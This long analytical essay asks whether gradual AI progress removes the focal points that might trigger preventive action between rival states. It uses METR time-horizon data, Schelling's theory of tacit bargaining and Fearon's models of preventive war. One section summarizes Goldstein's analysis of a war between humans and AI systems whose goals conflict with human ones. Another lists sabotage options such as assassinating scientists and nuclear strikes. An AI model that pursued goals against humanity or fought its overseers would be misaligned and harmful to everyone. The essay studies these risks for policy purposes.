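# Continuous AI progress and the absence of a salient trigger for preventive action

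## Preventive action and what continuous progress means

Governments sometimes use force or pressure on a rival that poses no immediate danger because they expect it to grow too strong to resist later. Scholars of international relations call this preventive action, and a number of strategists now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will give states a new reason for it. If one country's AI might eventually let it dominate the others, those others have a motive to stop the work while they still can, but they must decide when to act. Acting too early risks war over a danger that may never arrive, while acting too late means facing a rival strong enough to withstand the attempt. In some rivalries, an event such as a first nuclear test or an army massing at the border settles the timing. AI capability has so far risen fairly smoothly, so each stage looks much like the one just before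 it and does not stand out as the time to act.

Strategists disagree about how gradual AI progress affects the risk of war. Some think it defuses conflict. Others think it lets one side build up a decisive advantage before its rivals notice. Still others expect it to raise tension step by step until war breaks out.

### Prevention, preemption and the means available

Preventive action means using force, sabotage or coercion now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemption means striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example of prevention. A government acting preventively is reacting to a forecast rather than to what the enemy is doing this week,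 and it could usually wait another month without the forecast changing much.

Both the laggard and the leader in an AI race can have a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider states that fight to deny a rival the benefits of advanced AI and states that fight to keep those benefits for themselves. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but relatively higher where a state already has a monopoly and wants to preserve it.

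Preventive action can be as mild as sanctions or export controls, for instance on the chips that AI developers need. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the harsher options from least to most severe: hacking the computers on which a rival trains its models; deniable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut a site's cables; killing senior scientists; firing missiles with conventional warheads; and using nuclear weapons, including a burst high in the atmosphere whose pulse would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney expects each option to be much less likely than the one before it. A proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is also based on threats of such sabotage.

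How much a state needs a clear moment to act depends on the action it is considering. A government can tighten export controls a little every year as its worries grow, but it cannot launch a missile strike gradually.

### What a rival would be afraid of

Three terms recur in this literature. Burdette and Demelash use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that equals or beats people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at practically all intellectual work. A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

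A decisive strategic advantage is a relation between states, whereas AGI and superintelligence describe what a machine can do. The advantage depends on how far one state is ahead in time or capability, so a country that built superintelligence a few days before its rival would probably gain little from the lead. Delaney therefore does not think supremacy begins at any particular level of AI. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could be sure of winning and still expect to lose a city or two to its rival's surviving nuclear weapons. Delaney uses a separate term, overwhelming strategic advantage, for the case in which winning would do the holder almost no harm.

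None of these conditions has an agreed test. Two well-informed observers could disagree about whether the same model counts as AGI, and they would disagree more about whether its owner could now defeat everybody else.

### Continuity, speed and visibility

Continuous progress is improvement without large jumps. It can still be fast, and it can happen out of view. People often assume that continuous progress must be slow or visible, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI and war.

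Continuous progress can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimeter away. The comparison comes from a review of a 2023 report by Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who modeled what happens once AI starts to speed up AI research. His model has no sudden leap, but AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in only about three years. His best guess for the further step from AGI to superintelligence was one to twelve months. Forecasters used to call this kind of path a "slow takeoff", a name Davidson thinks is misleading. According to the review, AI on a gradual path is also more capable at every date before the end than on a path where little happens until one great breakthrough.

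The same point in symbols: let *h* be some measure of capability that starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months. After *t* months,

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

With a doubling time of seven months, *h* grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and with 3.6 months it grows tenfold. Even at the faster rate, it grows only about 4.5% in any one week, and that percentage is the same every week. An exponential curve may appear to bend sharply upward somewhere, but the bend moves when the axes change, and on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line. It therefore has no focal point, which is an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

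Visibility is how much of the progress outsiders can observe. A laboratory might improve its models a little every week in secret and show the result once a year, so gradual progress would look like a leap to a foreign government. Everyone might also see a sudden breakthrough as it happens.

### How METR measures progress

The best evidence on continuity comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) builds this measure in stages.

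They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds or less; one of about three seconds asks which of four files is a shell script. A hard one, rewriting a financial program to run some thirty times faster, takes eight hours. Next they paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 timed attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. (For 21 tasks they had to fall back on researchers' estimates.) Then they ran each AI model about eight times on every task, with automatic scoring. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

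probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the length of the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls off, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h* the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The last step was to plot each model's horizon against its release date.

A two-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be quicker. A 50% success rate is not reliable, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

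### The record since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025. In METR's later estimates, o3 reached two hours that spring, GPT-5 about three and a half hours in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly twelve hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each figure is at most about two and a quarter times the one before it.

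The step to Opus 4.6 looks the most like a jump, but the measurement was too imprecise to distinguish a small jump from the ordinary trend. The estimate more than doubled in two and a half months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict growth of about 1.6 times. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old task set had few tasks long enough to test such a model, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March that guess looked far too low, but the November figure, measured on different tasks, is close to it.

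In one case, some people had reason to expect a jump that did not come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly scaling up both their training runs and their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Developers did scale up both, and progress sped up somewhat, but without any very large jumps.

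That speed-up matters as much as the smoothness. In a January revision, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 and fitted the trend over different periods. The results can be compared with the original and November estimates.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019 to 2025, revised | 196 days | METR |
| 2023 to 2025, revised | 131 days | METR |
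| 2024 to 2025, revised | 89 days | METR |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months (110 days) | Kinniment and colleagues |

The pace roughly doubled, and yet there is no day on which it did so. In mathematical terms the slope of the line changed while its level never jumped. Even the size of the change depends on choices the analyst makes: for models since 2024, METR's old tasks give a doubling time of 109 days and the new ones 89. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues could say only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". So a government that planned to act when progress sped up would have had trouble dating that as well. (The cause may lie partly in AI's own contribution to research, which METR has assessed separately at the developer Anthropic.)

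### How far to trust the smooth curve

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and do not challenge the exponential growth. They note that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the smooth trend over time comes from the models themselves, not the method. They do dispute that equal multiples of the horizon mean equal gains in ability. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty, so a model needs only a modest gain in ability to go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one. Going from thirty minutes to five hours is also a tenfold rise, but much harder. A steady line on METR's chart can therefore hide ability that rises unevenly, though still without a jump.

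*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead tested the human times, allowing for failed attempts and for guesswork about the longest tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Another objection is that the tasks are too neatly defined. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own horizons at 80% success. METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot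 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). These are good reasons not to treat 27 hours as a measure of power in general, let alone military power. But they concern the level and speed of progress, and give little reason to think it comes in jumps.

An older debate concerned "emergent" abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues defined these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as abilities that are absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolation. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from all-or-nothing scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the dispute, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that finer measures smooth away some of the jumps in ability but not others.

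The record does not rule out a future break. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, has argued that someone may find a new kind of AI that works far better than today's, after which the old trends would no longer matter. The usual analogy is human evolution, in which a long line of apes used little more than sticks before one species built nuclear weapons. The only evidence against that possibility in METR's series is that seven years of large changes in how developers train models have not yet produced such a break.

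### What outsiders can see

METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, does not test all of them, and needs at least a week or two for each. In May 2026 it warned that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so for some months the most-watched measure of AI progress was least reliable for the strongest models. Intelligence services may be able to track progress better. Delaney expects China to follow American development closely through espionage, but adds that it is easier to learn what a laboratory has built than to predict how that will affect the balance of power.

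This uncertainty makes it hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the current pace. If a government had resolved to act once a rival's models reached twelve hours, the government's analysts could not have told it whether that moment was near or already past.

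## What focal points do in Schelling's theory

The belief that people need a conspicuous point to reach agreement comes from research on how they agree without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) studied what he called tacit bargaining, in which two parties cannot or will not negotiate openly, or would not trust each other's promises. He wrote early in the nuclear arms race, and the case that mattered most to him was two enemies already at war who both want to keep the war small.

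### Agreeing without talking

Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store and have no plan for meeting up. He can try to guess where she will go, but she will go wherever she expects him to look, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too.

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on about forty people, in what he called an unscientific sample. He had them name heads or tails, with a prize only if their partner named the same side, and 36 said heads while 6 said tails. When they had to tick one of sixteen squares, 24 out of 41 ticked the one in the upper left corner. He also told them to meet somebody in New York on a given day, without fixing a place or an hour. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. (He had asked people in New Haven,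 which may explain the station.)

If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i*, two people picked at random match with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². For heads and tails, this is about 75%, compared with 50% if both tossed a coin. For the squares, it is at least 34%, compared with 6% if both ticked a square at random.

An option can be popular and still be hard to coordinate on. People free to pick any number tend to choose 3, 7, 13 or 100, but when Schelling's respondents had to pick the same number as everyone else, two-fifths chose 1. There is no good way to single out one of the many favorite numbers, whereas 1 is unique as the smallest positive whole number. Uniqueness also mattered when people had to choose a meeting place on a map. Most went to the crossroads when the map had one crossroads and many houses, and to the house when it had one house and many crossroads.

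Precedent can also make an option stand out. The figure agreed in one wage settlement often sets the pattern for later ones, even where the circumstances differ, because everybody already has that figure in mind.

Discreteness matters because a party that gives ground has to show where it will stop. A negotiator who drops from 60% to 50% can hold there, whereas one who drops to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. Troops who fall back to a river can count on the enemy expecting a stand there. Elsewhere on the plain, the enemy has less reason to expect one, because a position a hundred yards further back is about as good. The best argument for stopping at a discrete point may be only "If not here, where?", since no other point stands out as clearly.

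A continuous scale can still have focal points of a sort. When Schelling asked people to name any sum of money, 12 of 41 wrote $1,000,000 and all but three chose a power of ten. Governments sharing the costs of UNRRA, a relief agency of the 1940s, considered many elaborate formulas and settled on 1% of national product. So although no point stands out on an exponential curve of AI progress, its axis has round numbers, and a government could pick one as a trigger. But whether a number is round depends on the units, since a time horizon of 1,000 minutes is 16 hours and 40 minutes.

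### When the two sides want different things

Rivals usually disagree about which point to settle on, so Schelling changed some puzzles to make every answer favor somebody. In one, if both players said heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and tails reversed the prizes. Sixteen of the 22 players favored by heads chose it, as did 15 of the 22 favored by tails. In another puzzle, two commanders each drew the line that their troops would occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, a battle followed. On each side, 14 people drew their line along the river, while the 15 who chose something else drew 14 different lines.

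Extra information could spoil the agreement. In one of Schelling's problems, two taxpayers with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 bill without conferring, and most people divided it in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an even split instead.

Researchers have since repeated the simpler puzzles with real payments and confirmed that people match well when their interests coincide, according to *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025). The results are much less favorable to his theory when interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, gave pairs of players two ways to share some money, labeled X and Y. The players got the money only if both picked the same one. A survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020),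 *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, gives the figures:

| What the two players get if they match | Share choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

If the players had tossed coins, their choices would have matched 50% of the time, so they did worse than chance when the difference in payoff was ten cents. At that difference, the players whom X favored were less likely to choose it than the other players were, as if each were deferring to the other. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players chose the option that paid them better. Both patterns led players to choose different options from their partners.

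This is a serious problem for the theory, because Schelling expected a conspicuous option to work as long as the conflict was small compared with the gain from agreeing, and ten cents is small compared with five dollars. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran such games with payments from a tenth of the usual size to three times as large, and found that higher stakes improved matching when both players got the same amount but not when their payoffs differed.

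People do better in games that look more like a territorial dispute. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues placed valuable discs on a grid and gave each player a base at one side. The players claimed discs simultaneously, and if they claimed the same one, both got nothing. When two discs were worth £6 and £5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the nearer one, even though for some of them it was the less valuable disc. Pairs could expect to collect about 65% of the money, compared with 49% when the discs were equally far from both bases. When the discs were worth £10 and £1, nearness made almost no difference (37% compared with 35%).

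Nearness may work better than a letter because it suggests ownership. The 2025 experiment changed the rules so that players lost only the discs that both had claimed, which made it safe to claim everything. Yet among 100 participants in 24 such games, only 35% to 63% claimed everything, depending on the game, and most of the others claimed an equal or nearly equal share.

Disagreement about the outcome seems to weaken focal points more than inequality as such does. In Isoni, Sugden and Zheng's *The Pizza Night Game* (2020), one player earned more wherever the two met, so they had no reason to disagree about the place, and labels still helped them to meet. Not knowing the other side's interests also weakens focal points. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues' *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019) found that the cues helped very little when players knew only their own payoffs.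 Hostile governments often don't know each other's interests either.

Laboratory games last one round and involve strangers and small sums, while armies adjust to each other over months and stand to lose far more. Still, a conspicuous line seems to make agreement somewhat easier when both sides want to stop and do not care much where. It is unlikely to bring agreement when they want very different things.

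### Why "no gas" can hold and "some gas" cannot

The main European armies of the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Schelling points out that they could have followed many other rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer, but each would have needed explaining, and enemies at war have little chance to explain. "No gas" needs no explanation, and both sides can see when somebody breaks it.

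Schelling explained the absence of atomic weapons from the Korean War in the same way. Some strategists in the 1950s argued that a small atomic bomb was just another weapon, since its effects overlapped with those of ordinary explosives. Schelling accepted the physics but thought they had missed the point. Atomic weapons come in a continuous range of sizes, so any limit on size other than zero would be arbitrary, and each side would wonder whether the other had the same limit in mind. He proposed a test in which people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize if all their limits agree. He predicted that people who chose simple limits would find partners, while those who chose intricate ones would find few or none.

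The rule against using nuclear weapons rests on a tradition of not using them. Governments can strengthen or weaken that tradition, and one use in war might end it permanently. Schelling thought that test-ban talks would strengthen it and that routine use of nuclear explosives to move earth would weaken it.

The limits in Korea were geographic. The peninsula had water on three sides and the Yalu River along much of its northern border. The 38th parallel and the narrow "waist" further north were places where an army could halt without seeming bound to go on. Borders work in much the same way. Troops who crossed a few miles into the Soviet Union would have had no obvious place to stop, so Soviet leaders could not have treated even a short advance as minor.

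Schelling later called such lines thresholds in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in passages that the philosopher Goldstein quotes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He defined them as finite steps in the enlargement of a war and thought that belligerents mostly recognize them rather than invent them. It is important whether a threshold applies to both sides, because if one side crosses it and the other has no equivalent step to take, the other will have trouble responding in kind.

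History is a weak test of the theory, because whatever line holds will look conspicuous afterward. In the Korean War, armies crossed the 38th parallel in both directions before the front settled near it, and China entered although American troops had not crossed the Yalu. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of the restraint in using gas. Schelling claimed only that his analysis helps people know where to look for limits, not how likely they are to find them.

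### Who needs a trigger

In all these cases, two parties both lose unless they settle on the same point. A preventive strike is different because one state can decide on it without the target's agreement. Between the two, the timing is close to a game of pure conflict, in which, as Schelling notes, a player's whole aim is to avoid a meeting of minds. An attacker would rather strike on a day that nobody expects, because the target could anticipate a conspicuous moment and be ready.

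So the lack of a focal point in smooth AI progress can help prevent a strike only if the attack, or what the attacker hopes to gain from it, depends on other people forming the same expectation.

A leader who can order a strike alone has no such problem. That leader may keep putting off the decision because next month will look much like this one, but Schelling's theory does not cover one person's hesitation. Most governments, however, spread the decision among ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs, and an official who thinks the time has come may not want to be the only one to say so. Schelling's account of riots fits this case quite well. Members of a mob are safe only if they act together, and if the police have removed the leaders, an incident can show everyone when to start. An incident could do the same for officials who already favor a strike.

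The comparison fails if officials disagree about whether the rival's AI is dangerous. They need evidence or political pressure, which an incident may also provide, but not by serving as a focal point. Officials can also talk to each other. Isoni and colleagues describe a version of the disc game in which players could make and revise their claims on screen for 90 seconds. Players looked mainly for efficient and equal divisions, and nearness affected only who got the larger share when several divisions were equally good. The argument from missing focal points is therefore fairly weak within a government, and it becomes weaker as power becomes more concentrated.

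Allies need a common signal more, because some measures work only if several countries take them. A country that stops selling chipmaking equipment achieves little if its competitors keep selling it. Each may be willing to stop if the others do, which is the kind of coordination problem Schelling described. But the costs will fall unevenly, and the experiments suggest that an obvious moment does not help much when each party would prefer a different one.

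Having several famous milestones could make coordination harder. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid students $5 for choosing the same item as a partner from a list of three. When the list held two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When Lincoln and Washington replaced the obscure presidents, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two presidents. Allies might similarly fail to act together if one is waiting for a developer to announce AGI and another for a training run of a certain size.

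Allies can avoid much of the problem of having no natural trigger by agreeing on a trigger in writing. Schelling observed that a neighborhood whose residents react only to one another may tip all the way from one ethnic group to another, because no percentage in between stands out as a place to stop. A housing quota can hold the neighborhood at an arbitrary percentage if somebody enforces it. An alliance could likewise set an arbitrary threshold for action. The lack of a natural trigger is therefore an obstacle to joint measures when allies have no such agreement, but it hardly restrains a country that can strike alone and needs its allies only to tolerate the result.

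A threat meant to deter, by contrast, works only through what the rival expects. The rival has to believe that going past some point will bring an attack, and on a smooth scale it can always ask why this level of AI should matter when the attacker tolerated one slightly lower. Salami tactics, in which the rival advances in small steps, exploit this weakness. The argument therefore holds for deterrent threats, because gradual progress does remove the natural places to draw a line.

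However, announcements can work surprisingly well in place of natural lines. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a player proposed the letter R just before the organizer cut off communication, and 8 of the 9 people who received the proposal chose R. Isoni and colleagues report a more rigorous result by Cooper and colleagues from 1993. Two players got 600 and 200 points if they agreed on who should get the larger amount, and nothing otherwise. Without communication, they settled on the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. This rose to 96% when the first player could send a single nonbinding message.

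A government could announce a line in the same way. But the second player in that game had a strong reason to give in, since refusing meant getting nothing. A state that expects to gain a great deal from crossing a line will hold back only if it believes the threat, and even a clearly stated threat may be a bluff.

Schelling's argument applies most directly after a strike. The attacker and target are then enemies who both want to avoid all-out war but have little time or trust for negotiation, which is the situation he wrote about. The target has to judge whether it has seen the whole attack or only the beginning, so the strike's limits need to stand out more than its date.

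Schelling noticed that aggression in one place sets rough bounds for the reply, and that retaliation somewhere else is much harder to recognize as limited. A preventive strike does not answer a particular act of aggression, so it has no such bounds. The attacker can still rely on differences of kind, for instance by using hackers but no missiles, or by hitting only computing sites. Smooth AI progress leaves those distinctions intact but makes it unclear what would satisfy the attacker. If nothing set apart the level of AI at which the strike came, the target cannot tell how much it may rebuild without inviting another strike, and may conclude that it cannot rebuild at all. A missile strike on the target's home territory would also cross a national border, one of the few limits that both sides could have been sure of. The absence of a clear trigger may therefore do less to prevent a strike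 than to make the resulting war harder to contain.

### Limits in a war with AI systems

Goldstein extends this reasoning to a war between humans and AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game. If both sides show restraint, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

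If one side thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 0.4*p* from restraint and 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) from total war. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. Each side needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, and focal points often provide one between human armies.

Goldstein thinks many focal points would be missing in a conflict between humans and AI systems, because they depend on each side having similar things to lose. Countries at war both have civilians, so each can spare the other's in the hope of the same treatment. Any general-purpose AI system might be able to fight, which would leave no obvious AI civilians to spare. AI systems may also have no territory, and the data centers that run them may stand inside human cities. Biological weapons kill people but don't damage computers. Even tit for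 tat requires both sides to know what counts as an equivalent response.

Goldstein's proposed remedies would create some of these similarities in advance. Developers could keep civilian and military AI clearly apart, and governments could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Another proposal adapts the "price list" that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955 and would match each human city to a particular computing cluster.

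One objection is that today's leading models learn from so much human writing that they would probably recognize a coastline or a ban on germ weapons as a limit about as readily as people do. That helps with recognition, which was Schelling's main concern, but AI systems still have no civilians or cities. Some symmetry may remain, because AI systems need electricity and working factories. A nuclear war could therefore be as disastrous for them as for people, and "no nuclear weapons" might survive as a rule. Two states racing to build AI are in a much better position than Goldstein's adversaries, because both have cities, borders and data centers, and either could answer an attack on its computing sites in kind.

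## When a gradual shift in power leads to war

A missing focal point matters only if some government has a reason to attack. Political scientists often explain such reasons by treating war as a failure of bargaining. Their models can also be used to compare gradual and sudden shifts in power.

### Why rational states would ever fight

War destroys things, so two states that expect the same result from it could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

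More generally, let the whole stake be worth 1, *p* be the first state's chance of winning a war, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two states' costs of fighting. Both states then prefer peace if the first state's share lies between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. To get this result, Fearon has to assume that there is some true probability of victory, that the states do not enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the stake finely enough.

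A rival's growing strength therefore does not by itself explain a preventive war. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer the other side concessions. For war to occur, something must prevent such a deal, and Fearon identifies two main possible obstacles.

One is private information. Japan's leaders knew in 1904 that their army was better than Russia's leaders believed, but they could not prove it without giving away how they planned to win. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later want to break. (Fearon also allows that some stakes may be impossible to divide. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), replies that states could then draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, if they trusted each other to accept the result.)

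Fearon attributes preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will be able to insist on terms better for itself. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

Before the First World War, for example, Austrian and German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have enforced that promise, and a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break it. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

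### Fearon's condition for preventive war

Fearon's model of preventive war runs over an endless series of periods, such as years. In each period, a rising state and a declining state divide a stake worth 1. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes the whole stake from then on. War also has a one-time cost *c* for the declining state, measured in units of one period's stake.

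Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. The rising state's chance of winning is *p*(now) in the first period and *p*(next) in every later period. Both states know all these numbers and are risk-neutral.

A stake of 1 in every period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state fights at once, it can therefore expect

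(1 − *p*(now))/(1 − δ) − *c*.

If it waits, the best it can get in the first period is the whole stake. The rising state may promise to be generous afterward as well, but it will have no reason to keep that promise. It will instead demand *p*(next) + *c*(1 − δ) in every later period, which leaves the declining state exactly as well off as if it fought then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − *p*(next))/(1 − δ) − *c*].

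Fighting now is worth more than this whenever

δ*p*(next) − *p*(now) > *c*(1 − δ)².

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, which makes the right-hand side 0.01. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.42. The declining state attacks, because fighting is worth 6 periods' stake to it and waiting is worth 1.9. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.325, the left-hand side is −0.0075 and the declining state does not attack, because waiting is worth 6.175, slightly more than fighting.

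Twenty of these small steps also take the chance from 0.3 to 0.8, but the condition for war fails at each step. The declining state therefore never fights, although it loses most of what it had and ends up with only a tenth of the stake. To keep the peace, the rising state can demand only 17.5% of the stake in the first period, whereas it could have demanded 40% if its power were going to stay the same.

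### When power shifts smoothly

Small steps can still be dangerous if they follow each other quickly. Twenty steps could take twenty years or twenty weeks, and a state hardly discounts a payoff that is only a week away. The danger therefore depends on how much power shifts per year. Fearon's article covers a single step, but the same comparison works for a smooth change.

Let *r* be the discount rate per year, and let *C* be the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the stake. Suppose that the declining state puts off a war for a short time and holds the whole stake in the meantime, which is the best offer it could receive. Per year of delay, it gains the share *p* that it would on average have lost by fighting. It also gains *rC* by paying for the war later. But if the rising state's chance of winning grows by *v* a year, the declining state loses that much of the stake in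 all later years, and a permanent loss of *v* is worth *v*/*r* today. Fighting now is the better choice when *v*/*r* is greater than *p* + *rC*, or

*v* > *r*(*p* + *rC*).

With *r* = 0.05, *p* = 0.4 and *C* = 5, the limit is 0.05 × (0.4 + 0.25), or 3.25 percentage points a year. The rising state can always make an acceptable offer if power shifts more slowly than that, but a faster shift makes war rational, however smooth the shift is.

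If war costs enough, the declining state won't fight however fast power shifts. Fighting is worth (1 − *p*)/*r* − *C* to that state. When *C* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*r*, this value is negative, and the state would do better to give up the whole stake forever. In the example, that happens when war costs more than 12 years of the stake.

Patience makes preventive war more likely, because a government that cares about the distant future has more to lose from a permanent decline. In the following figures, *p* stays at 0.4 and *C* at 5 years.

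| Discount rate per year | Fastest shift compatible with peace | Cost above which war is never rational |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point a year | 30 years of the stake |
| 5% | 3.25 points a year | 12 years |
| 10% | 9 points a year | 6 years |

The limit also increases as the rising state grows stronger. At a discount rate of 5%, it is 1.75 percentage points a year when the rising state has a 10% chance of winning. Once that chance passes 75%, the declining state will not fight, however fast power shifts. The declining state is therefore most tempted to attack early in the shift, when the rising state is still weak and the evidence about its future is probably poorest.

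A government that knew all the numbers in this calculation would not need a visible event to know when war had become rational. If power shifts slowly at first and then faster, war becomes rational on the day the speed passes the limit, though that day looks much like the one before. But real governments do not know their odds of winning a war to within a few percentage points, let alone how fast those odds are changing, so officials may still wait for some event to convince them.

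### What the numbers might be for AI

METR's time horizon, a measure of AI capability, doubles about every 3.6 months, but nobody has a good way to convert that growth into a change in *p*, the probability of winning a war. The change could be large or close to zero.

As a rough illustration, suppose that AI raised the leading country's chance of winning from 40% to nearly 100% over three years, which is about how long AI takes in Davidson's model to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs to being able to do all of them. The chance of winning would rise by about 20 points a year, roughly six times the limit in the main example. Even if AI had a much weaker effect on military power, the yearly shift would still exceed the limit.

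The damage expected from a war discourages an attack, and if the war went nuclear, that damage could easily outweigh 12 years of whatever was in dispute. But *C* measures damage relative to the stake, and the stake may also grow. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may fear losing its independence, and it would accept far more damage to prevent that than to keep a border province. Faster shifts in power and higher stakes could therefore both make war more tempting, with the fear of nuclear war as the main restraint.

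*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, in which case they will not see the shift in power coming. The article nevertheless argues that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. It thinks this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. (Fearon has since written about AGI himself, in a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.)

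Several of Fearon's assumptions may make war more likely in his model than in practice. For example, the rising state makes all the demands in his model, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. A declining state that could bargain for some of those savings would have more reason to wait.

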